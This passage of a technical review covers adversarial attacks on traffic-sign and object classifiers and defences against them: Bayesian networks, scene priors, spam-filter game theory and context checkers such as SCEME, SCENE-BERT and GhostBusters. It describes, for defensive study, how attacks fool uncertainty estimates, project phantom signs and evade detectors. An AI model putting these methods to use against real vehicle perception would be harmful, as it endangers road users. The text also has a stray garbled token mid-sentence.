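Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks using HMC, dropout, ordinary variational inference and *function-space* variational inference, a newer method that works with the functions networks compute instead of their weights. The attacker had full access to the networks and ran PGD for 40 steps, each time attacking the average of ten networks drawn from the posterior. The final test averaged 100 networks. The table gives robust accuracy for a small convolutional network on the first two datasets and a larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

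| Method | Digits, limit 0.3 | Clothing, limit 0.1 | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.6% | 6.7% | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Variational inference | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Function-space variational inference | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary network | 1.1% | 8.0% | 4.7% |

All these figures are below the 10% expected from random guessing, and the Bayesian networks did no better than the ordinary one. Researchers using only weaker attacks could easily have missed this. Under FGSM, for example, function-space inference kept 43.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 24.0% for the ordinary network. Feng and colleagues also tried smaller limits and found no clear advantage for Bayesian networks there either.

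### Fooling the uncertainty

A Bayesian neural network could still be useful if its uncertainty were high whenever its prediction was wrong. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and altered images, rejected those with the most uncertain predictions, and measured accuracy on the rest, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first scores 12.5%.

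The PGD+ attack has two stages. The first takes 40 steps to make the averaged prediction wrong, and the second takes another 40 to lower the uncertainty while staying within the original perturbation limit.

In a third task, the system had to reject unfamiliar images, such as pictures of clothing shown to a network trained on digits. The attack altered only the clothing pictures and was designed only to lower the network's uncertainty. The table gives the scores for networks trained on digits.

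| Method | Altered digits | Unaltered clothing | Altered clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 60.2% | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.3% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| Variational inference | 20.3% | 83.9% | 18.0% |
| Function-space variational inference | 17.5% | 84.1% | 15.5% |

All four methods rejected unaltered pictures of clothing almost perfectly. After the attacker altered those pictures, three of the methods mostly rejected the genuine digits instead. HMC scored 60.2% on altered digits, which is better than random rejection, although Feng and colleagues describe every method as failing to detect adversarial examples. HMC scored 41.3% on pictures of clothing under PGD+. A more accurate posterior seems to make uncertainty harder to manipulate, but Feng's group could run HMC only on a network with about 100,000 weights, so whether a more accurate posterior would also help a larger network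 is still unknown.

The near-perfect scores on unaltered clothing did not predict the scores under attack, because nobody had chosen those pictures to make the sampled networks agree. The networks had learned nothing about clothing, so they tended to give different answers. An attacker searches a vast number of possible alterations for one that makes the networks confidently give the same wrong label. Even if uncertainty were high on 99.9% of the misclassified images within reach, the attacker would need only one of the others. The勝search is efficient because uncertainty is computed from the networks' outputs, so the attacker can follow its gradient.

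As in any ensemble, disagreement between members does not reveal an error they all make. Dropout is especially prone to such errors because its members are all parts of one trained network.

An attacker can also raise a system's uncertainty so that it rejects genuine inputs. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, attacked a very small Bayesian network trained on digits, with pictures of letters as the unfamiliar images. Small alterations nearly erased the difference between the network's uncertainty about digits and about letters. Raising its uncertainty about digits was easier than lowering its uncertainty about letters. For a car, that would mean the easier attack is to make the system too uncertain about a real stop sign to act on it.

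Recent papers still propose uncertainty as a warning signal. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) found that dropout uncertainty rises sharply when FGSM, PGD and a similar attack alter pictures of faces. In their standard form, these attacks are designed to change the label, not to keep uncertainty low. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) tested robustness by running FGSM on each of 100 sampled networks separately, which is weaker than a repeated attack on their average.

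*USAD* (2026) compares the uncertainty of whole batches of images with that of clean ones. It limits the rate of false alarms and remained effective against an attack designed to evade it. In a car, the closest equivalent to a batch is a run of frames showing the same sign. These frames are much more alike than separate images, so the method might not work as well there.

### Training Bayesian networks on attacks

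If Bayesian averaging isn't enough, a designer can combine it with adversarial training. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) built robustness into the likelihood, the term p(D | w) in Bayes' rule. Feng and colleagues found the same double softmax and wrong average in its code. On pictures of clothing, these errors raised HMC's measured robust accuracy to 40%, compared with about 6% under a correct attack. Feng and colleagues also objected that changing the likelihood this way departs from proper Bayesian inference.

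In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua answer this kind of objection by including the attacker in the probability model. They assume that the network receives an altered image x' drawn from a distribution of possible attacks, and replace the likelihood of each label with

p(y | x, w) = average over x' of p(y | x', w)

Training on a mixture of attacks favours weights that work across many of them. Without this defence, a Bayesian network's accuracy on digits fell from 96% to 6% under a 50-step PGD attack. A network trained with it kept 70% accuracy under attack and reached 97% on clean images.

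Conventional adversarial training reached only 14%, but it was a weak baseline because it used single-step attacks. Every network in the test was also Bayesian, so the improvement from 6% to 70% is evidence for training on varied attacks but leaves open whether averaging over weights adds anything to that training.

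## What can a prior from the scene do against a confident error?

Before a car can apply a scene prior to a classifier's output, it has to remove the prior the classifier already has. A network trained mostly on speed limit signs tends to predict "speed limit" when an image is unclear, which is sensible only where those signs are as common as they were in training.

### Replacing the training frequencies

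Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the standard correction. For each label k, divide the classifier's probability p_k by the label's share of the training images, t_k, and multiply it by the label's share in the current scene, s_k. Then rescale the results so that they sum to one:

corrected p_k = p_k × (s_k / t_k) / [ p_1 × (s_1 / t_1) + … + p_K × (s_K / t_K) ]

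The same correction is simpler on the raw scores. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) removes the old prior by subtracting ln t_k from each label's score. Adding ln s_k then applies the new prior.

The formula assumes that only the frequencies differ between the training set and the scene. Each type of sign, such as a stop sign, has to look the same at a junction as it does in the training set. The classifier's outputs also have to be close to the true probabilities. If an overconfident network is right in only 90% of the cases where it assigns a probability of 99%, its evidence supports odds of about 9 to 1, not 99 to 1.

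When these assumptions hold, the correction can help a lot. Saerens and colleagues trained small networks on equal numbers of two classes and tested them on medical data in which one class made up 20% of cases. Correcting the outputs with the true class frequencies raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% for diabetes and from 68.0% to 79.1% for liver disorders. For breast cancer, where the network was already 91.3% accurate, accuracy rose only to 92.6%. A prior matters most when the evidence is weak, so it should help less against a successful attack, which produces evidence that looks strong.

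A network may also learn a prior that differs from its training frequencies, so *Prior2Posterior* (2024) divides by the model's own average output instead of by those frequencies. This raised the accuracy of ten published results by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points on photographs with very unequal class sizes.

### A stop sign read as a speed limit

Suppose a classifier has only two labels and was trained on equal numbers of stop and speed limit signs. It labels an altered stop sign "speed limit" with 99% confidence. Because the training classes were equal in size, the likelihood ratio is 99 to 1 in favour of "speed limit".

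At this kind of junction, stop signs outnumber speed limit signs by 50 to 1. The posterior odds for "speed limit" are therefore 99/50, a probability of 66%. The prior makes the system much less confident but doesn't correct the error. At a junction where stop signs are 200 times as common, the odds for "speed limit" fall to 99/200, and "stop" becomes the more probable label at 67%.

| Classifier's confidence in "speed limit" | Likelihood ratio | After a 50 to 1 prior for "stop" | After a 200 to 1 prior for "stop" |
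|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 66% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 95% | 83% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99.5% | 98% |

At 99.99% confidence, neither prior comes close to correcting the error. How often each sign appears in the training set also matters. If the training set had contained three speed limit signs for every stop sign, 99% confidence would correspond to a likelihood ratio of only 33, and the 50 to 1 prior would have been enough to correct the error.

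In the sticker experiment, a prior of only 1.2 to 1 would have reversed LISA-CNN's closest error. But even a 200 to 1 prior would not have reversed GTSRB-CNN's error at 30 feet, because the speed limit would still have been ahead by at least 2.5 to 1.

The calculation uses only the score and the prior, so it gives the same answer when the sign really is a speed limit sign. At the 200 to 1 junction, the car would overrule a genuine speed limit sign it had read with 99% confidence. On average this reduces errors, because only one sign in 201 at such junctions is a speed limit sign. But the remaining errors all happen at the same few junctions. If one junction has an unusual sign that the classifier reads correctly with 99% confidence, every car with this prior will overrule that reading on every trip.

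### How much harder does the attack become?

On the log-odds scale, a confidence of 99% in "speed limit" is a margin of 4.6, and 99.99% is a margin of 9.2. For every image, the 50 to 1 prior subtracts 3.9 from the margin and the 200 to 1 prior subtracts 5.3. An attacker has to push the classifier's margin 5.3 further to get the same error past the 200 to 1 prior.

How much more the attacker must change the sign depends on how sensitive the margin is to the image. Let L be the most that the margin can change when someone alters the image by one unit of length. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) shows that the smallest change that flips a decision is at least the margin divided by L. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) still presents guarantees of this kind as a basis for certified robustness. A prior of 200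 to 1 therefore increases the necessary change by at least

ln(200) / L ≈ 5.3 / L

Suppose an unaltered stop sign has a margin of 6 for "stop". If L is 4, the alteration must have a length of at least 6/4 = 1.5 without the prior and 11.3/4 = 2.8 with it. If L is 40, the prior raises the minimum only from 0.15 to 0.28, and the larger alteration may still be hard to see. L can differ greatly from one image to another. The 2017 paper recommends measuring it near the image being classified, because even a very robust classifier must have sharp transitions somewhere between its labels. Where the transition from "stop" to "speed limit" is sharp, a slightly larger alteration is enough to overcome the 5.3 that the prior adds.

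The attacker can also choose another wrong label. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) computes the bound for each wrong label separately and takes the smallest. A junction prior may favour "stop" over "speed limit" by 200 to 1 but over "yield" by only 2 to 1, which adds 5.3 to the margin over "speed limit" but only 0.7 to the margin over "yield". An attacker who only wants cars not to stop may now find "yield" the easier target.

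The prior makes the attack easier in the other direction. A genuine speed limit sign that the classifier reads with 99.9% confidence has a margin of 6.9. At the 200 to 1 junction, an attacker who wants cars to read it as "stop" has to reduce that margin by only 1.6.

### How much should the prior count under attack?

A fixed shift of 5.3 is correct for ordinary signs. If an attacker can alter every sign, the evidence is less reliable and the prior should count for more. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, proved how much more in a simple model. The measurements of two classes follow bell curves of equal width, centred on +μ and −μ, and the attacker can move each measurement by up to ε. With q as the logarithm of the prior odds for the negative class, the best rule chooses the positive class when

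(x·μ) × (1 − ε/‖μ‖) > q/2

Without an attacker, ε is 0 and the formula is Bayes' rule. As ε grows, the factor in brackets reduces the weight of the evidence but doesn't change the prior. When ε reaches ‖μ‖, the attacker can move both class averages to the same point, which makes the measurement useless.

One of their examples has μ = 1, ε = 0.5 and a negative class four times as common as the positive one. Let the positive class be speed limit signs and the negative class stop signs. Bayes' rule chooses "speed limit" when the measurement is above 0.69, while the robust rule requires 1.39. Their formulas give these error rates:

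| Rule | Error without an attack | Error when every sign is under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Robust rule | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always answer "stop" | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Under attack, Bayes' rule does worse than ignoring the camera, and the robust rule does only slightly better than ignoring it. The robust rule also makes more errors than Bayes' rule on unaltered signs. This trade-off arises because one class is more common than the other. In this model, the two rules are identical when both classes are equally common.

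In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) found the same constant prior term when the attacker can change every measurement by up to ε. Unequal class frequencies normally make a problem easier, since guessing the common class is right more often. They showed that against strong attacks, a moderate imbalance can instead raise the robust rule's error on unaltered inputs. In a symmetric version of the model, this happens once ε exceeds half the distance from the midpoint to a class average.

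These results assume that an attacker alters every input as harmfully as possible. Real signs are rarely altered, so a car needs a rule that accounts for the rate of attacks.

### Evidence with a ceiling

A score of 99.99% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9,999 only if nobody has tampered with the sign. Suppose someone has altered one stop sign in 1,000 and the classifier reads 90% of the altered signs as speed limit signs. Then at least 0.09% of all stop signs produce a "speed limit" reading. Even if the classifier reads every speed limit sign correctly, the likelihood ratio for that reading is at most 1/0.0009, or about 1,100.

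If successful attacks produce the same range of scores as genuine speed limit signs, a likelihood ratio R taken at face value becomes approximately

adjusted ratio = 1 / (1/R + 0.0009)

For low scores the first term dominates and little changes. For high scores the second term dominates, and the ratio levels off. At the junction with the 200 to 1 prior, the results are:

| Confidence in "speed limit" | Ratio at face value | Adjusted ratio | Posterior at face value | Adjusted posterior |
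|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 91 | 33% | 31% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 1,000 | 98% | 83% |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 | 1,110 | 99.98% | 85% |

With the ceiling, the car still makes the error because "speed limit" remains more probable, but it now gives "stop" a probability of at least 15%, however high the score. If one stop sign in 100 were altered, the ceiling would fall to 111 to 1, and the car would read "stop" at this junction whatever the camera recorded, even if the sign were a genuine speed limit sign.

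More frames do not raise the ceiling, because the same sticker is in all of them. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect in police line-ups. In its example, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but in 1% of line-ups a flaw in the procedure leads 90% of witnesses to pick the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. After the first few, additional witnesses who agree reduce it, because long runs of agreement are much more typical of a flawed line-up than of a fair one.

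A very high score can be suspicious for the same reason. If half of all successful attacks produce a score above 99.9999%, but only 1% of genuine speed limit signs do, the likelihood ratio for such a score is 0.01/(0.0009 × 0.5), or about 22 to 1, which is much weaker evidence than an ordinary high score provides. An attacker who knows this can stop the optimisation at an ordinary score.

### Forecasting the attacker

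The figure of one altered sign in 1,000 treats all attacks alike. A more complete calculation considers which original sign could have become the one in front of the camera. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, developed this approach for spam filters:

P(observed message | spam) = sum of P(original | spam) over all originals that the spammer would turn into the observed message

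They started with *naive Bayes*, a filter that adds the log-odds of each word to the prior log-odds and marks a message as spam if the total exceeds a threshold set by the penalties for the two kinds of error. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that bring the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. In the experiments, each added word cost 1 and a delivered message was worth 20.

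Of 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94 before the spammer changed anything and all 481 afterwards. A filter that accounted for the spammer's strategy missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adapted filter missed 164.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the adapted filter knew the spammer's costs and gains exactly and that the spammer expected an ordinary filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the two sides never reached an equilibrium in the word-adding test. Words that helped spam through in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and then they became useful again.

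Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, relaxed the assumption that each side knows the other's costs and beliefs. They used *adversarial risk analysis*, in which the defender treats the attacker's choice as uncertain and forecasts it by simulation:

1. Draw a hypothetical attacker with random gains, costs and beliefs about the filter.
2. Find the attack that this attacker would prefer.
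3. Repeat this many times, and use the share of attackers who choose each attack as its probability.
4. Weight each possible original message by the probability that an attacker would turn it into the observed one.

In Naveiro and colleagues' main test, a spammer could add one word to a message, and the method classified more than 90% of messages correctly. Accuracy stayed above 87% when they gave the real attacker different beliefs from those they had assumed. The method did better than a filter that treated the attacker's beliefs as known when that filter was badly wrong about them, but allowing for too much uncertainty made the method slightly worse when the filter was right.

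In the notation of *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), an ordinary classifier computes p(y | X = x'), as if the observed x' were the original input X, while an adversary-aware one computes p(y | X' = x'), where X' is an input that someone may have altered.

Summing over all possible originals is infeasible for images. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values, usually with 256 levels each. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) therefore moved the simulation of attacks into training, for classifiers that supply gradients. Arce and colleagues applied the same idea when they trained their network on varied attacks.

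Arce and colleagues also tried inferring the original image from the altered one at run time. They used the training images as a stand-in for all possible originals, and weighted each by the probability that an attack would turn it into the observed image. Two versions of this method were 77% and 81% accurate on digits under a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 70% for the network trained on varied attacks. But accuracy on clean digits fell from 96% to below 90%, and the system has to keep the whole training set available. Its probabilities were also poor, with an average logarithmic error, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, of at least 3.5 on clean digits, compared with 0.12 for the undefended network. A scene prior needs good probabilities to work with, so this method would be a weak basis for one.

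### Where the prior can go wrong

Justifying a prior of 200 to 1 against a speed limit sign takes roughly 600 junctions with no such sign in the relevant position, which is enough to be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.5%. If a survey covers only 200 junctions and finds none, the share could still be 1.5%, or about 66 to 1. Few surveys have 600 examples of each combination of road type, junction layout and country. Using the raw counts as the prior would be worse, because a count of zero gives a prior of zero, which no image can overcome.

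Saerens and colleagues proposed estimating class frequencies from unlabelled images. Their method starts with the training frequencies, corrects every output, averages the corrected outputs to get new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies stop changing. It worked well enough for moderately rare classes, with an average estimate of 14.7% when the true share was 10%. The same error of 4.7 percentage points on a true share of 0.5% would change prior odds of 200 to 1 against the class to about 18 to 1. The method also needs many images from the same kind of scene, and altered signs among them would distort the estimate.

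Another danger is counting the context twice. A network may already use the surroundings, as YOLO seemed to do in Lu and colleagues' cropping test. If the junction has already raised the odds of "stop" tenfold inside the network, multiplying them by 200 raises them 2,000-fold in total. Cropping tightly around the sign reduces the problem, as does training a separate model to judge whether sign and scene fit together, instead of multiplying two numbers that are not independent.

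Road works and new signs are harder to handle, because that is when a car most needs to read the sign itself. A prior from an old map would override a temporary speed limit sign that differs from the map. The remedy is to allow for such changes in the prior. Suppose 1% of junctions have road works, where stop and speed limit signs are equally common. The share of speed limit signs becomes 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 1%, so the prior falls from 200 to 1 to about 100 to 1.

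An attacker can also choose where to attack. A prior that averages 200 to 1 over a city gives no such protection at a junction where the true odds are 3 to 1, and an attacker can use a map to find that junction.

The rate of attacks can change, just as their locations can. Suppose cars begin to distrust speed limit readings at junctions, so attackers give up and the measured rate falls from one stop sign in 1,000 to one in 100,000. If the manufacturer updates the model with the new rate, the ceiling on the evidence from a speed limit reading rises from about 1,100:1 to 111,000:1, and the old attack works again. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filters went through a similar cycle. Fixing the model's attack rate at the level expected under a weak defence is safer than repeatedly fitting it to recent counts.

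### When to slow down instead of choosing a label

A car doesn't have to act on the most probable label. In Dalvi and colleagues' experiments, blocking a legitimate message was far worse than letting spam through. Under the mildest of their three penalties, the filter blocked a message only when the odds of spam were above 5.5 to 1, and under the harshest only above 500 to 1. For a sign reader, missing a stop sign is the expensive error. The costs below are invented, in arbitrary units, for a quiet junction:

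| Action | If it is a stop sign | If it is a speed limit sign |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1,000 | 0 |
| Slow down and look again | 10 | 10 |
| Stop | 0 | 50 |

If p is the probability of a stop sign, the expected losses are 1,000p for driving on, 10 for slowing down and 50(1 − p) for stopping. To minimise expected loss, the car should drive on when p is below 1%, stop when p is above 80%, and slow down in between.

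The ceiling on the evidence now changes what the car does at the 200 to 1 junction. Without the ceiling, a reading of 99.9999% leaves a stop sign with a probability of 0.02%, and the car drives on. With it, the probability is 15%, the expected loss from driving on is 150, and the car slows down. No score is high enough to make the car drive on at any junction where the prior for "stop" is stronger than about 11 to 1. The car never has to work out whether the sign is altered, but it is briefly delayed at the few such junctions that really do have a speed limit sign.

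Slowing down is a form of abstention, which an attacker may want to cause. Arce and colleagues tested a system that rejected the most uncertain half of its inputs. The attacker tried to make genuine digits look uncertain and pictures of clothing look familiar. At every attack strength, networks trained on varied attacks were more accurate on the accepted images than the methods that use backward reasoning. Arce and colleagues left the step from robust predictions to robust decisions for future work.

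The losses assigned to each action also have to change with the place. On a motorway, where speed limit signs might outnumber stop signs by 100,000 to 1, an attacker could alter a speed limit sign to read "stop". With the same ceiling of 1,100 to 1, the probability of a real stop sign would be about 1.1%, and driving on would have an expected loss of 11. Under the junction's table, the car should slow down, because slowing down has a loss of only 10. If braking suddenly in fast traffic has a loss of 100 instead, the car should drive on.

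## How well do checks against the scene detect altered signs?

A scene prior requires someone to count how often each sign occurs in each kind of place. A *context checker* instead learns from ordinary images which surroundings go with each kind of object, and raises an alarm if a label doesn't fit. For example, a speed limit sign beside a stop line and a zebra crossing should raise an alarm. The checker doesn't supply the correct label, so the car still has to decide what to do after an alarm.

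### How SCEME compares an object with its surroundings

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built a context checker called SCEME for the detector Faster R-CNN. It starts from the regions that the detector proposes as possible objects:

1. SCEME links every region to every other region, and to an extra node that represents the whole scene.
2. Each region has a list of numbers, r, that describes its appearance. SCEME updates this list with information from the whole scene and from the other regions, giving more weight to regions whose position, size and content make them relevant.
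3. Learned filters called gates control the updates. An update gate u sets how much of the old description to keep, and a reset gate g sets how much of it to use when new information arrives. The gate values therefore reflect how the region relates to its surroundings.
4. The region's *context profile* joins its appearance to the gate values: x = [r, u_regions, u_scene, g_regions, g_scene].
5. An *autoencoder* for the label that the detector chose then checks the profile.

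An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the input from them. SCEME has one for each class of object, trained only on unaltered examples of that class. Suppose that profiles had two numbers, which were always nearly equal for speed limit signs. The autoencoder for that class could then store a single number, their average. It would rebuild a typical profile of (0.9, 0.8) as (0.85, 0.85), which is close. If the detector misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and the profile was (0.9, 0.1), the same autoencoder would return (0.5, 0.5), a much larger error. SCEME raises an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold.

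Another autoencoder learns what ordinary background looks like. It can reveal a hiding attack, because a region that contains a stop sign should not fit the label "background".

### A thousand altered stop signs

Li and colleagues tested SCEME on 1,000 altered stop signs from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. Faster R-CNN mislabelled all of them. The researchers set the threshold to allow a given rate of false alarms on unaltered regions, then counted how many altered signs SCEME detected. They compared SCEME with feature squeezing, which Warren He's group had already broken, and with a version of SCEME whose autoencoders received only the appearance numbers.

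| False alarm rate | Feature squeezing | SCEME, appearance only | Full SCEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 33% | 54% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 52% | 67% |
| 1% | 0% | 64% | 74% |
| 5% | 3% | 83% | 89% |
| 10% | 8% | 91% | 93% |

The gate values helped most at the strictest threshold, where they raised detection by 21 percentage points, but they added only two points at the loosest. Much of SCEME's success therefore seems to come from appearance, since an altered stop sign doesn't look much like a typical member of the class it is mistaken for. Appearance and scene context are hard to separate completely, because the appearance numbers include some information about the rest of the image.

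A comparison by *AUC* also suggests that knowing which objects occur together is weak evidence by itself. The AUC is the probability that a checker rates a randomly chosen altered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect checker scores 1. When stickers changed an object's label in COCO images, SCEME scored 0.989 and the appearance-only version scored 0.972. A simpler checker based on how often classes appear together scored 0.546, barely better than guessing, but it scored 0.810 on PASCAL VOC, which has only 20 classes.

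The paper opens with a stop sign misread as a speed limit sign, but the experiment could not include that error because COCO has no speed limit class. Li and colleagues had autoencoders for stop signs, background and ten other classes, including cars, dining tables and giraffes. A dining table at a road junction is far more out of place than a speed limit sign and looks less like a stop sign, so detection could well be lower when a stop sign is misread as a speed limit sign. The team also added the stickers digitally, and designed the attacks to fool Faster R-CNN but not to evade SCEME.

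### Why most alarms would be false

Because altered signs are rare, even a checker with a false alarm rate of 0.1% can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one sign in a million is altered. Among a billion signs, 1,000 are altered, and a checker with SCEME's 54% detection rate catches 540 of them. It also raises about a million false alarms on the others, so only about one alarm in 1,850 is correct.

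A car that reads 200 signs a day would meet an altered one about every 14 years and raise a false alarm about every five days. If the threshold were loosened to catch 93% of altered signs, only about one alarm in 107,500 would be correct. At the 54% detection rate, half of the alarms would be correct only if the false alarm rate fell to about one in 1.85 million unaltered signs.

The proportion of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common attacks are. If attackers altered one sign in 1,000, about 35% of alarms would be correct at the strictest threshold in the table. But Li and colleagues counted false alarms per region, and Faster R-CNN often proposes several regions per object. With five regions per sign and independent errors, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per region becomes about 0.5% per sign.

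With the invented losses for the quiet junction, slowing down is worthwhile only if the probability of a stop sign is at least 1%. If an alarm is right once in 1,850 times, the probability that the sign is altered at all is only 0.05%. The alarm alone would not justify slowing down, but it could do so when combined with a scene prior that already favours a stop sign.

### Describing the scene as a sentence

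SCEME relies on values from inside Faster R-CNN, so it doesn't work with YOLO and needs retraining whenever the detector changes. Members of the same group removed this restriction with SCENE-BERT, which needs only the detector's list of objects and positions. It turns this list into a sentence and checks the sentence with a language model (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*).

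SCENE-BERT divides the image into nine cells, three across and three down. Each object becomes one word that combines its class with its cell, such as "bus, centre". COCO's 80 classes give a vocabulary of 720 words. The language model learns to fill in missing words from human-labelled scenes. To check a new scene, SCENE-BERT hides each word in turn and computes how probable it is given the others. The least probable word determines the score of the whole image:

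score = smallest value over all words w_i of P(w_i | the other words)

A score below the threshold triggers an alarm. If an attack makes the system label a bus on a city street as a giraffe, "giraffe" should have a probability near zero given the scene.

Yin and colleagues generated 10,000 attacks of most kinds on each dataset. The table gives the AUC for attacks on Faster R-CNN.

| Checker and dataset | Wrong label | Hidden object | Object that isn't there |
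|---|---|---|---|
| SCEME, PASCAL VOC | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| SCENE-BERT, PASCAL VOC | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| SCENE-BERT, COCO | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

SCENE-BERT was almost useless at detecting hidden objects in COCO. The images contain nearly eight objects on average, and removing one person from a group still leaves an ordinary scene.

Plausible substitutions also went undetected. One attack changed a keyboard into a laptop next to another laptop, and a second changed a person into a horse beside another person. SCENE-BERT also raised a false alarm over an unaltered photograph of a person lying on a cow with a boat nearby. Its training data had no examples of a boat beside a cow. More training data would remove some of these false alarms, as Yin and colleagues suggest, but an unusual road junction may still trigger the same one in every car that passes.

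Yin and colleagues argue that attacks do less harm when the false label fits the scene. A car that mistakes a bus for another car will still avoid hitting it, and reading a stop sign as "yield" may not cause an accident. The argument is reasonable for the bus but weak for the sign, because stop signs often stand where drivers cannot see crossing traffic in time. An attacker who wants cars not to stop can also choose a label that fits the junction.

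COCO's vocabulary is also a problem for road signs, because it has no classes for stop lines, zebra crossings or street nameplates, the objects that distinguish a junction from the road leading up to it. If the sentence contains only cars and people, a speed limit sign may fit as well as a stop sign. Yin and colleagues also left out images with a single object because these offer no other words to compare, which would exclude a lone stop sign on an empty road.

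### Signs that are only projected

Context has been more useful for checking whether a real sign is present than whether a sign has been altered. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues studied "phantoms", images of signs, people or cars that an attacker projects onto a surface or shows on a screen. In one demonstration, a stop sign that appeared for an eighth of a second in a billboard advertisement made a Tesla on autopilot stop in the middle of the road. This is an appearing attack, and it needs no optimisation because the phantom looks like a sign.

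Their defence, GhostBusters, is a committee of four small networks that examine different properties of a detected sign:

- The context network receives the surroundings with the sign itself blanked out, and estimates whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network looks for textures such as bricks or leaves showing through the sign.
- The light network looks for unusual brightness, since a projected sign usually emits more light than a painted one reflects.
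- The depth network uses the apparent movement between video frames, which differs between near and distant objects.

A fifth network combines the internal outputs of the other four, which carry more detail than four votes would. To train the context network, Nassi and colleagues cut pieces out of road images, some with a sign at the centre and some without, and blanked out the centre of each.

The dataset contained recordings of genuine signs, made while driving through city streets at night, and of phantoms on nine surfaces. On 5,108 test images, the committee detected 99.4% of the phantoms with no false alarms, compared with 97.6% for a single network trained on the same task. At least two of the committee's members disagreed on 90% of the images. Across seven sign detectors, the committee reduced the average success rate of phantom attacks from about 90% to below 1%.

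The absence of false alarms is not conclusive. Nassi and colleagues chose the threshold to produce that result, and even if all 5,108 images had shown genuine signs, the true false alarm rate could be as high as one in 1,700. The test images also came from the same recordings as the training images, so the result may not hold for new surfaces or in daylight.

The team then ran eight white-box attacks, which the committee withstood better than any member alone, by an average of more than 50% in accuracy. An attacker using a projector controls the projected pixels but not the wall behind them or the headlights shining on it. Depth helps less with signs than with phantom pedestrians, because real signs are flat too.

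A real stop sign with stickers on it passes most of these checks. It stands on a post where a sign belongs, reflects light normally and has the right depth. Only the surface network might detect the stickers, but its training examples were projections, not stickers. The context network cannot distinguish a stop sign from a speed limit sign because it never receives the sign's face.

### Attacking the detector and the checker together

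In *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021), SCEME's designers and their colleagues tested the system against an attacker who knows about it. The attack had to make Faster R-CNN give a chosen wrong result without SCEME raising an alarm. In most settings, it fooled the detector more than 85% of the time and passed the context check more than 80% of the time, so at least 65% of attempts in those settings must have done both.

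SCEME's high AUC was measured against attackers who ignored it. The detectors that Warren He's group combined had been tested the same way. The checker and the detector process the same pixels, so an attacker can search for one alteration that fools both. Yin and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows how the checker works but lacks its weights and training data, and so develops the attack on a substitute checker. They concluded that robust context checking is still an open problem.

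Their attacks could change the whole image, including the other objects, so that the surroundings matched the false label. An attacker with stickers can change only the sign, but can still influence SCEME because each context profile includes the sign's own appearance. Stickers on the sign cannot change the output of a network that receives only the surroundings, like the one in GhostBusters, although a poster or a painted line nearby still could.

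To catch a misread stop sign, such a network would have to predict which sign belongs in the blank space, not just whether a sign belongs there. It would then be a scene prior learned from images, and a confident enough misreading could still outweigh it.

### Newer checks and vision-language models

A check from 2026 compares two models that do different jobs. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, pair an object detector with a segmentation model, which marks the exact outline of each object. Two findings match if they overlap by at least half and have the same label. The consistency score combines the matched shares of the two lists:

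C = 2 × C_det × C_seg / (C_det + C_seg)

If the detector reports ten objects, the segmentation model reports eight, and six match, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75, and C is 0.67. A low C triggers an alarm.

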